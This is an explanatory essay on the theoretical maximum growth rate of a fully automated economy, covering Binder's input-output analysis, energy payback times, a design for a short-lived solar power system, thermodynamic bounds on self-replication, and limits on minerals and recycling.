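Binder combined tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and had a computer choose the cheapest method for each product. Only 97 of the 398 sectors were similar enough to compare across the years. Using only comparisons in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and removing equipment meant for people gives a growth rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling in about seven months. Less reliable comparisons and further savings raise the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year,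 or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower rates in this range have much better support than the higher ones.

### From a year to days

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar starting figure with a shorter calculation in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note misprints trillions as billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all the new value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to speed this up by a factor of two to four, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

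The note's second method starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The note lengthens this to between one and two years, because a growing robot population needs new factories and hurried construction is expensive. It then cuts the estimate by up to half because AI would replace human planning and design work. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

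The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method, and both calculations use the same government statistics. Binder's calculation is more complete because it includes the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that doubling times would keep shrinking. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant fraction each time production doubles. They estimate from studies of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became twice as easy to make, at which point the growth rate would also double. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote. They estimate that the Earth could power 100 trillion, a billion times more, or about thirty doublings. By their middle estimate, the doubling time would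 fall from a year to a few hours over those doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar's middle estimate implies a very short schedule. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and all thirty doublings take less than six years. Their most aggressive estimate ends with robots that double in under a second, which no physical manufacturing process could match. They therefore look to biology for a limit and suggest days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

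Rats show that matter can organize copies of itself this quickly, but they grow from food that already contains complex molecules, and they do not have to make steel or chips. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold them back. Construction delays also limit growth. In Binder's simple model, an economy with a half-year construction delay would still take four weeks to double even if its machines became a thousand times as productive. To double in hours, it would also have to put up its buildings in hours or days.

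Smaller machines might copy themselves faster, since they have less material to move and can finish each cycle sooner. In a comment on Binder's third part, an engineer estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth scale could double in about five weeks, compared with about a year at full size. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not follow this rule. The miniature shop would also eventually have to build full-sized machines, or its output would be of little use.

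### Objections to the yearly doubling

Binder's readers have disputed his treatment of chips more than that of any other input. Some expect the production of advanced chips to slow the first few doublings because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chip plants would be only a small part of the capital in a growing economy, even at pessimistic prices, and that an economy can order more plants to compensate for slow ones. He added that he had not studied the matter in detail and that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck.

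Expensive chip plants would affect growth very differently from a slow supply of chips. Suppose chip plants are 2 percent of all capital. If they became ten times as expensive, the economy would need 18 percent more capital for the same output, and its growth rate would fall by about 15 percent. But if chip production could not grow faster than 20 percent a year at any price, and nothing could replace chips, the whole economy's growth would soon slow to 20 percent a year. Input-output tables include the cost of a chip plant, but not how fast its suppliers could expand. Binder also treats the economy as closed, so an imported chip counts as if an American plant had made it by American methods. His third part includes some delays, such as the roughly 90 days it takes to make an advanced chip. The dispute remains open for the early years, when the supply chain would have to grow fastest.

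Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This is a little over four doublings, and it assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task. Once they were all doing it, output could grow only as fast as the workforce or its skill. Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then, but the tables contain no evidence of this.

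Others ask who would buy all the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary wants could absorb at least three doublings. For growth beyond that, his argument relies mainly on competition between countries. If two countries start with equal production, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years. This gives rivals a strong reason to keep building, but countries that trusted each other, or had agreed on limits, might prefer to consume more.

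The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts growth explosions in general. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he points out that most economists expect growth to decline, that scientific progress appears to have slowed, and that many technologies are close to their physical limits. Electric motors, for instance, are already about 90 percent efficient. He also argues that if machines took over the design of machines, other bottlenecks such as hardware production and energy would soon appear.

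Most of these points do not affect Binder's yearly doubling, because it requires no new inventions after full automation. An economy can grow by building more motors that are 90 percent efficient, without improving their efficiency. The points are stronger objections to Davidson and Hadshar, whose shrinking doubling times depend on steady improvement through some thirty doublings. Binder replies to the economists that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen, and he grants that this forecast may be right.

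Vasco Grilo accepts that Binder has shown such growth to be possible, but writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that the analyses "say very little about its likelihood". Governments might forbid it, for example. Binder answers that a ban would have to hold everywhere, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than the rest. That is a political judgment, and production tables cannot support it. Binder's third part also shows how far actual growth can fall below the maximum. By his calculation, the American economy of 1947 could have doubled in well under a year if labor had been free. But labor was not free, people consumed most of what they made, and output took decades to double.

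## The energy needed to build the next machine

An economy with free labor and no consumers would still need energy for construction. Smelting, rolling and hauling all use energy, and the power stations that supply it are built using the same smelters and workshops. If a power station takes years to generate as much energy as was used to build it, extra robots cannot double the number of power stations in months.

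### Energy payback as a speed limit

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time, T, is ten days. A field of 1,000 such panels generates 10,000 megajoules a day, enough to make 100 new panels if it has no other use for the energy. The copying rate b is then a tenth per day, or 1/T. The growth rate g is b minus losses, so

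g ≤ 1/T.

If new panels start work at once, the doubling time can be as short as 0.69T, which is about seven days here.

A short energy payback time is necessary for fast growth but not sufficient. The calculation ignores the labor, factories and time that construction requires, and it assumes that all the electricity goes into building new machines.

Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, made the same argument about reactors. He treated all the world's reactors as one large plant. If a reactor takes five years to generate the energy used to build it, and capacity grows 20 percent a year, new reactors take all the energy the existing ones generate, leaving none for the rest of society. Pearce called this a cannibalization effect. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) uses its title term for any energy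 industry whose rapid growth uses up the output of its existing plants.

Pearce calculated that nuclear power would have to grow 10.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand, and that an energy payback time of ten years would limit its growth to 10 percent a year. The formula for the limit, one divided by the payback time, is sound, but the ten-year figure comes from a 1985 source whose estimates for one grade of uranium ore ranged from 1.5 to 92 years. Damon Binder finds payback times of around one year for present-day power sources. If that holds for reactors, Pearce's limit is about ten times too low.

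A fast-growing fleet of power plants performs very differently from a single plant (Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi, 2010). A solar panel that takes one year to generate the energy used to make it (its energy payback time) and lasts 25 years returns 25 times that energy. But a fleet of these panels growing at a rate of 0.5 a year uses half its output to make new panels, and at a rate of 1 a year it uses all of it. However long its panels last, a fleet uses a fraction gT of its output to grow, where g is the growth rate and T is the energy payback time.

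The limit has had little effect on the world economy so far. Jarvis's *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society* puts long-run growth in world primary energy use at about 2.5 percent a year. With an energy payback time of one year, growth at that rate takes a fortieth of the energy output.

### An economy that runs on today's solar panels

In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculated a payback time for every industry in his production tables. For steel, this is how long the industry must run to make the steel needed for an equal amount of new steelmaking capacity, including the steel its suppliers use. He kept the emergency schedule and again left out equipment that exists only for people.

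With present fuels, the payback time is 18 days for the steel industry, 29 for machine-tool makers, and 41 for oil and gas extraction. Each payback time sets an upper limit on the growth rate of the whole economy, and the lowest limit is 9 a year, from oil and gas. The economy itself can grow at 1.15 a year. This is higher than the 0.88 in the previous section, probably because the 1.15 figure leaves out construction delays.

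Binder then replaced fossil fuels with electricity from utility-scale solar panels. The payback time for electric power rose to 1.57 years, by far the longest of any industry he lists, and the limit on the growth rate fell to 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year. An economy that runs on these panels therefore needs at least about 13 months to double.

The whole solar economy grows more slowly still, at 0.48 a year, and doubles in about 17 months. The payback time of 1.57 years includes the electricity used to make panels and wiring, but it assumes the factories that make them already exist. In a growing economy, those factories have to multiply too, along with the mines and machine shops that serve them. At this growth rate, new power plants and their suppliers use 0.48 × 1.57, or about three-quarters, of all electricity. The remaining quarter goes into expanding everything else.

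Switching from fossil fuels to today's solar panels therefore cuts the maximum growth rate by more than half. An economy could start on fossil fuels, but Binder expects the carbon dioxide to become a serious problem long before the fuel runs out. Better power plants would increase growth only to a limited extent. When he set the cost of energy to zero, the growth rate rose from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and was then limited by the industries that make machine tools and steel.

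### The energy in a kilogram of material

The payback time of a power plant depends on how much material it contains and on the embodied energy of each kilogram. Physical law sets a minimum for the second. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes a certain amount of energy no matter how clever the furnace is. This minimum, the thermodynamic floor, is the Gibbs free energy of the transformation, which engineers can calculate from standard chemical tables. Binder used these figures for his own power system:

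| Material | Embodied energy today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminum | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon in power switches | 66 | 8 |

Steel and aluminum have less room for improvement than the table suggests. The figures for today's processes count the fuel burned to generate electricity, which contains considerably more energy than the electricity itself. This matters most for aluminum, because smelters make it with electric current. The best iron and aluminum plants use about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio. Further savings usually require extra equipment, such as another stage of heat recovery, which also takes energy to make.

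Copper differs because most of it comes from sulfide ores, and turning the sulfur into sulfuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal requires, so making copper could in principle release energy overall. But a ton of copper takes about 200 tons of rock, and crushing and grinding it uses far more energy than the chemistry does. The theoretical minimum doesn't include this energy, which depends on the quality of the ore.

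Energy savings can be hard to achieve even when producing a material takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum. This is the case for titanium, where every attempt to replace the standard process has failed. Most common materials fall within a fairly narrow range of energy per kilogram, whereas designers can vary the thickness of a part by a factor of hundreds. Using less material is therefore the best first step towards a shorter energy payback time.

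### A power system built for one year

Binder designed a solar power system on this principle, with help from the AI model Claude. Every part is meant to last only one year. Most of the mass in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors, which is of little use to a fleet that doubles every few months. He chose solar power because fossil fuels are finite and nuclear plants take too long to build, although in theory all three could generate the energy used to build them within days or weeks.

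The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, staples included. Its two layers of perovskite, a class of light-absorbing crystal, are each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared. The perovskite takes little energy to make. Almost half of the panel's embodied energy is in the plastic sheets around it, and much of the rest is in thin coatings of aluminum oxide that keep out water.

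Making a square meter of this film takes 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site it averages 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. Most of the whole system's energy payback time comes from the equipment that collects, moves and stores the electricity.

Copper cables carry the current from the panels to a converter in the middle of each one-hectare field. The converter raises the voltage from 1,500 volts to the 500,000 that a long line needs, since a higher voltage allows a thinner conductor. Modern converters would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks. Binder uses ordinary silicon instead, which makes the magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy. The line is bare aluminum on steel towers.

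The system stores electricity for the night in iron-air batteries. Charging removes the oxygen from iron ore to leave metallic iron, and discharging combines the iron with oxygen again. The batteries return only about 55 percent of the electricity, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, so the field needs about a third more panels. But iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain, and a lithium-ion battery takes about ten times as much material to make for the same storage.

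The energy cost of a system with storage and a 1,000-kilometer line, per watt of average power delivered, is as follows.

| Part | With today's processes (MJ) | At the thermodynamic floor (MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cables, converters and line | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Payback time | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

Distance matters about as much as chemistry. With today's processes, the payback time would fall to 4.3 days if the factories stood next to the panels, nearly as low as the floor for a 1,000-kilometer line. With a 3,000-kilometer line, it would be 28 days. Leaving out the batteries would cut the payback time to 1.7 days for factories next to the panels, but they would stop every night. At 1,000 kilometers, leaving out the batteries lengthens the payback time to 12.3 days, because the line has to carry the whole day's output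 around noon and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

### Adding the factories and the waiting

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the system double every week. But this figure, like the 1.57 years for today's panels, assumes that the factories already exist.

One machine the system needs is a cell for smelting aluminum. Binder's cell takes 2.6 million megajoules to build. It produces about 810 tons of aluminum a year, with an embodied energy of 62 million megajoules, so in about 16 days the embodied energy of its output equals the energy used to build it. If the cell ran for decades, the energy used to build it would add almost nothing to the embodied energy of each ton of metal. In a rapidly growing economy, however, most cells are new. Their average age is 1/g, which is 19 days if the economy doubles every 13 days. Spread over 19 days of output, the energy used to build the cell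 nearly doubles the embodied energy of the aluminum.

Binder made this correction for all 36 processes in the supply chain. The total payback time becomes

T = T₀ + gK,

where T₀ is the 10.4 days without factories and K measures how much energy the factories contain. Each process contributes to K its share of T₀ multiplied by the time its equipment takes to process as much energy as it contains. Aluminum smelting accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days, so it contributes about 46 of the total of 154 (in days squared). Making silicon switches accounts for only 0.12 days, but the plant takes 151 days to process its own energy, so it still contributes 17.

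Faster growth makes the equipment younger and so lengthens the payback time, which slows growth again. At the maximum growth rate gT equals 1, and solving

g(T₀ + gK) = 1

gives g = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. The payback time is then 18.7 days instead of 10.4, and the doubling time is at least 13 days.

Waiting for materials and factories also slows growth, in the same way as the construction delays in the previous section. The delay for the power system averages only 2.4 days, much of it spent waiting for sunrise after the robots lay out the panels. Most factories take two to three weeks to build. Smelters and kilns take up to five weeks because their brick linings crack if heated too quickly. Including both kinds of delay lowers the maximum growth rate to about 16 a year and raises the doubling time to about 16 days.

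These figures assume that all the factories are close together. Binder also tried delays of up to twelve days for every trip between sites. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month in all four of his designs, which have lines of 0 or 1,000 kilometers, each with and without storage.

### How much of the design exists

Several of the components are unproven. Perovskite panels of this type have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but no one makes them on a large scale, and the design requires 25 percent from a thin film that has spent up to a year outdoors. The battery's iron-based catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. The design also depends on robots that can build and install everything without human help.

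Worse panels or a simpler catalyst would do limited damage. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make, the payback time at 1,000 kilometers, excluding factories, would rise from about 10 days to 26. If they wore out every month, replacing them would take about 6 percent of the system's output. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55 percent to about 50. Binder cautions against taking the precise numbers seriously but considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials. That judgment seems right for the power system without its factories.

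The factories are the weaker part of the estimate. A newer version of Claude sized the lightest plant that could do each job and last a year, and estimated how long each would take to build. Nobody has built such plants. Binder compared the ten most important designs with equipment in similar industries today. Most of the designs were between one and six times lighter for the energy they process, and the trucks were 19 times lighter because he assumed they would run around the clock. When he used today's equipment instead, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, before any delays. That is still far shorter than the 13 months that today's solar panels allow, and it does not depend on Claude's proposed factory sizes.

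Neither figure is a forecast for a whole economy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains than aluminum and plastic film, and Binder thinks they could well multiply more slowly. In his tables, even free energy allowed a growth rate of only about 1.5 a year, or a doubling in five and a half months. To grow faster, the economy would also have to improve its machine shops and steel mills. Supplies of copper, tin and cesium would become a problem at larger scales.

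### Organisms that double in hours

Some living things reproduce much faster than Binder's power system. The fastest-growing algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) double every couple of hours in good conditions. They are a better comparison for self-reproducing machines than the rats and fruit flies in the previous section, because they live on sunlight and simple chemicals rather than ready-made food.

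An alga captures energy, uses it a few thousandths of a millimeter away, and builds the equipment for the next cell inside itself, so it needs no transmission line or separate factory. The closest equivalent in Binder's design is the bare film, which takes 28 hours to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Equipment that algae do without accounts for the other two weeks of the doubling time. But algae cannot generate electricity, hold up a roof or send energy to another continent, so they could not run an industry. Binder allows that very small machines that used power where they captured it might double their energy supply in several days. If they had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would have the same energy requirements for storage and transmission as his larger system.

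### England's bound on the heat of copying

Physicists have also looked for the minimum energy that self-reproduction requires, whatever the copies are made of. The best-known result, from *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013), starts from the fact that any molecular process can in principle run backward. The more heat a process releases, the less likely the reverse becomes. One bacterium often turns into two, but two almost never turn back into one bacterium and its food, so copying must release heat.

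Let b be the rate at which a replicator makes copies, and δ the rate at which a new copy falls apart into exactly the ingredients it came from. England's bound is

q + s ≥ ln(b/δ).

Here q is the heat released per copy, in units of Boltzmann's constant times the temperature (about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules), and s is the change in the entropy of the replicator and its ingredients. The bound implies that copying a more durable replicator must release more heat. England applied it to an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and would take about four years to break down. The minimum heat for this molecule is about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts tens of millions of years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not copy DNA in an hour.

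For the bacterium *E. coli*, England estimated the chance that every chemical link in its proteins would break within one 20-minute division. The cell has about 1.6 billion of these links, and each lasts around 600 years, so the chance is extremely small and the minimum heat is large. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* gives the published result, that *E. coli* releases at most about six times the minimum. England (2012), a preprint also titled *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, had put the ratio below three, which shows how much the ratio depends on the estimate of that chance. By the preprint's figures, the cell releases about 5 megajoules of heat per kilogram of new dry matter. Making a kilogram of steel takes a similar order of energy, but the bacteria grew on a broth that already contained the building blocks of proteins.

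England also noted that a replicator could lower its minimum energy requirement by using parts that wear out sooner, because in England's formula this makes the reverse process more likely. Binder's one-year equipment saves energy for a different reason, which is that it uses less material.

Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's underlying relation in a different way and considered its physical ideas serious. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general theory but argues that it does not limit how fast replicators grow and die. If single copies regularly turned back into their ingredients without help, the same laws would require the ingredients to form new copies without help, and faster than copying produces them, so the replicator would not really be reproducing. Real replicators decay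 into something else. A dead bacterium, for example, does not turn back into sugar and oxygen, so its death rate has no fixed relation to the heat released when it formed.

Kolchinsky replaces δ with the rate at which *E. coli* actually dies, about once in 2,000 generations. The bound then requires only 7.6 units of heat, less than a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The bacterium releases about 330 billion units.

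Kolchinsky's objection applies even more clearly to machines, since a worn-out robot turns into scrap, not ore and electricity. Even if the bound applied, it would not limit how fast machines copy themselves. As England points out, it restricts only the ratio of the copying rate b to the decay rate δ, so copying could be ten times faster with the same minimum heat if the copies also fell apart ten times faster. For a 100-ton factory that doubles every year and has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the formula would give a minimum of about two units of heat, or 8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the factory were all steel, separating its iron from the ore would take at least 660 billion joules.

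## Whether the raw materials run out

Rock rich enough in metal to be worth mining can run out, since each doubling of a stock of machines takes as much metal as all the machines built before. Manufacturing does not destroy atoms, though, and a worn-out motor contains nearly as much copper as a new one.

### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that people can extract at a profit now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part that would be profitable to extract at the time of the estimate. Crustal abundance is an element's average share of the Earth's crust, including all the rock that nobody would consider mining.

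For copper, these measures differ enormously. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists world reserves of 980 million tons. Known deposits hold about 1.5 billion tons, and geologists expect undiscovered ones to hold another 3.5 billion. The top kilometer of land contains very roughly 20 trillion tons, nearly all of it in ordinary rock with a grade (the metal's share of the rock) of about 0.005 percent.

Reserves also change. In 1970 the world had copper reserves of about 280 million tons. Miners have since produced 712 million tons, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large as in 1970. USGS compares reserves to a working inventory, because companies explore only as far as their business requires. This is one reason predictions that a metal would run out by a certain date have failed so often.

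However, that record comes from a slowly growing economy. At the present mining rate of 23 million tons a year, copper reserves would last 43 years. If mining doubled every year, they would last about five years, and prospectors would have to find as much copper in months as they used to find in decades. Adding all the other known and undiscovered deposits would extend the supply to only about seven years.

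### What poorer ore costs

A metal becomes more expensive to extract long before it runs out. Copper miners blast and haul rock, grind it to powder, and float off the copper minerals. This produces a concentrate of about 30 percent copper, which goes to a smelter. If the ore's copper content falls from today's average of about 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent, each ton of copper will require 400 tons of rock instead of 200, with roughly twice as many trucks and mills and twice as much energy. The smelter's costs per ton of copper stay the same because it receives the same concentrate.

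Binder assumes that the cost of mining and milling a ton of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade. He cites a comparison of 34 metals by Fizaine and Court, in which halving the grade raises the energy for the whole process, including smelting, by only about half. The energy for mining and milling alone can more than double, because poor ore often needs finer grinding.

Binder then estimated how much more mining equipment each ton would need if the economy were several times its present size. For copper, he assumed that nearly all of the 800 million tons ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy would take another 800 million. The table gives the equipment needed per ton as a multiple of today's.

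| Material | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | at most 1.4 | at most 1.4 | at most 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.35 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | under 4, with seabed mining |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Oil | 2 | not enough oil | not enough oil |

For zinc and lead, Binder expects a multiple of two to three over the first several doublings. Together, all these metals lower his growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77, which adds about eight days to a doubling time of ten and a half months. The effect is small because mining is about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital, and a growing economy needs iron more than any other metal.

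This is good evidence about only the first few doublings. An economy that doubles every year is ten times as large after just over three years, and the estimate for copper is already doubtful by then. Ten times 800 million tons is 8 billion, but the USGS figures add up to only 5.6 billion, including undiscovered deposits and the copper people had already mined by 2015. Binder says his extrapolation probably breaks down at that point.

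Oil is different because people burn most of it. Binder estimates that about a third of the 1,570 billion barrels extracted so far went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that remain, and an economy five times as large would need at least 2,500 billion. Factories can make liquid fuel from coal or natural gas, and electric machines don't need it, so producers would have to switch methods as oil ran short. Growth would be much slower if it were powered by today's solar panels.

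### The mineralogical barrier

The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that the cost of scarce metals would jump at some point. Iron and aluminum are common enough that rocks contain them at every grade from rich to poor. He proposed that copper instead occurs in two separate forms, with little rock at grades in between. A tiny part is in ore deposits, as grains of its own minerals. The rest is in ordinary rock, where single copper atoms replace other atoms inside silicate crystals.

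Millers can separate grains of a copper mineral from the surrounding rock, but to extract single copper atoms scattered through the rock, they would have to break down all of it chemically. Estimates of the energy required range from 100 to 1,000 times as much. The grade below which this becomes necessary, called the "mineralogical barrier", is probably near 0.1 percent for copper. Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, lists tin, tungsten, silver, lead and zinc among the metals that industry would eventually have to extract from common rock.

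The chemistry behind the barrier is well understood, but the gap in grades is less certain, because companies drill where they expect ore and have little reason to sample rock that is too poor to mine but richer than average. Cesium is a partial parallel. In the dataset *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources*, deposits of the main cesium mineral cluster at two grades, 2.40 and 0.035 percent cesium oxide, so getting the same amount of cesium from the poorer group takes about 70 times as much rock. But both groups are ore deposits, so the dataset does not test Skinner's claim about ordinary rock.

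Even if the barrier is real, it limits the supply of copper much more than the supply of wire. Producing copper takes 37 megajoules per kilogram. If half of that goes into mining and milling, and crossing the barrier multiplied that half by 100, the total would be close to 1,900 megajoules per kilogram. An aluminum wire that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much, so replacing a kilogram of copper with aluminum takes about 38 megajoules. Aluminum makes up 8 percent of the crust and has no such barrier. Engineers would switch to it long before anyone ground up ordinary rock for copper, although aluminum windings make motors and transformers about 1.3 times as large.

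Substitutes for some other metals are much worse. Motor magnets that have to work at high temperatures contain 2 to 4 percent dysprosium, a rare-earth metal. Ores contain the rare earths in fixed proportions, so getting a ton of dysprosium means mining and processing 50 to 100 tons of rare earths. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their volume, so robots that used them would need heavier motors.

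### Which elements a solar economy uses up first

Binder also calculated how much of each element his fast-growing solar power system would need. If it covered all the land on Earth, the system would supply 6 petawatts (PW), or 6,000 terawatts (TW). The world now uses about 18 TW. Quantities in the table are in millions of tons, and the last column shows how large the system could get before it used up today's reserves.

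| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Reserves last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 | 61 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 69 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

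Cesium and iodine, both ingredients of the light-absorbing perovskite, would run short within two doublings of today's power use. Most products that contain cesium use only a few grams, and *Cesium* (Tuck 2026) reports that no official production figures exist. Rubidium can often replace cesium, but it comes from similar deposits in even smaller quantities. Binder thinks perovskites without cesium should be possible. If they are not, the economy could go back to silicon panels and grow more slowly.

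Iodine is easier to replace from another source. *Iodine* (Schnebele, 2026) reports that the oceans hold about 90 billion tons, at a concentration of 0.06 parts per million. One kilogram of iodine is therefore spread through nearly 17,000 tons of seawater, and lifting that much water by one meter takes about 160 megajoules. A square meter of Binder's film contains roughly 3 grams of iodine, so lifting the water would add about half a megajoule to the 4.1 megajoules already needed to make the film. Separating the iodine from the water would take more energy. Kelp can do part of the separation, since certain species accumulate as much as 0.45 percent of their dry weight in iodine, and seaweed was a major commercial source until 1959.

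Binder writes that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land. His table supports this only if we count undiscovered copper. Known deposits hold enough for 1.7 PW of panels, which would cover a little over a quarter of the land. To reach 5.7 PW, miners would also have to find and extract all 3.5 billion tons that geologists think are still undiscovered. Designers could replace much of the copper with aluminum, which Flanagan lists as a substitute in power cables and electrical equipment.

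Mining speed may limit growth before the size of the deposits does. At the 16-day doubling time in the previous section, the power system would grow from 18 TW to 1,100 TW in about three months. Miners would have to extract almost all of today's copper reserves in that time, a job that would take present mines more than 40 years.

### Gold and silver in electronics

One reader of Binder's series objected that electronics need gold and silver, and that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. The calculation is plausible. Ordinary rock contains about 4 parts per billion of gold, so a year's output of 3,300 tons would require about 800 billion tons of rock. If crushing and dissolving each ton cost $150, the total would be about $120 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy.

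But machines do not need that much gold. Electronics account for only 7 percent of gold consumption (Sheaffer, *Gold*, 2026), while most of the rest goes into jewelry, bars and central bank vaults. Seven percent of a year's mine output is about 230 tons. At that rate, the United States Treasury's 8,130 tons would supply electronics makers for 35 years. If their demand doubled every year, world reserves of 66,000 tons would last between seven and eight years. By then, manufacturers would have to use much less gold per device, as they already do by coating cheaper metals with a thin layer of gold alloy.

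The objection is stronger for silver. *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (Silver Institute, 2026) puts industrial demand at 657 million ounces, or about 20,000 tons, out of a total of 1.13 billion ounces. Reserves are 610,000 tons, which would last 30 years at the industrial rate but less than five if that demand doubled yearly. Silver comes mostly from lead, zinc, copper or gold mines (Hartingh, *Silver*, 2026), so miners can't easily raise silver output on its own, though a boom in copper and zinc would bring more of it. Copper conducts electricity almost as well as silver, and Binder's solar film contains no silver.

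### What recycling loses

Once an economy stops growing, it needs new metal only to replace what it loses. If it recovers a fraction r of a metal each time products wear out, then after n cycles a stock of M tons has shrunk to

M × rⁿ.

If each cycle recovers 90 percent of the metal, 48 percent is left after seven cycles and 10 percent after 22. The blog Do the Math uses this calculation to argue that a circular economy is an illusion and that modern industry will eventually run short of materials. With 99 percent recovery, the stock takes 69 cycles to halve.

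Recycling losses matter much more when equipment is short-lived. Seven recycling cycles take 210 years if machines last 30 years, but only seven years for Binder's one-year solar panels. At 90 percent recovery, a 100 TW system would lose about 900,000 tons of iodine a year, more than 25 times the current annual production of all countries except the United States, which does not publish its figure.

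The losses are also more manageable than the formula suggests. Suppose an economy kept today's 800 million tons of copper in products that last 30 years, and recovered 90 percent of the copper from discarded products. It would need 2.7 million tons of new copper a year, less than an eighth of what miners now extract, and known and undiscovered deposits would last over 1,800 years. Lost copper also stays on Earth, and a dump containing 0.5 percent copper would be as rich as the average ore today. Metal becomes hard to recover when it is spread thinly, as dust, paint or traces in other alloys.

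Recycling today relies heavily on clean factory offcuts. In 2025, American recyclers recovered 760,000 tons of copper from manufacturing scrap and only 160,000 tons from old products. Scrap from old machines also couldn't supply much of the metal for a fast-growing economy. If the stock of machines doubles every year and each machine lasts ten years, the machines that wear out each year contain about a thousandth of the metal needed for new ones.

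### The Moon and the asteroids

Lunar soil is about two-fifths oxygen and one-fifth silicon by mass, and in most places iron and aluminum each make up 4 to 15 percent. A factory there would have plenty of material for structures, glass and wire. But carbon and nitrogen each make up only about 0.01 percent, most of it from the solar wind, so extracting a kilogram of carbon takes roughly 10 tons of soil.

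Binder's aluminum cell contains 45 tons of carbon electrodes. Collecting that much carbon on the Moon would mean processing about 450,000 tons of soil, which holds enough aluminum to keep the cell running for decades, so a lunar smelter would need electrodes made of something else. Each square meter of Binder's plastic solar film would take about 600 kilograms of soil for its carbon, but a thin sheet of glass could replace most of the plastic because the Moon has no rain or wind. Frozen deposits near the poles may also hold some carbon and nitrogen.

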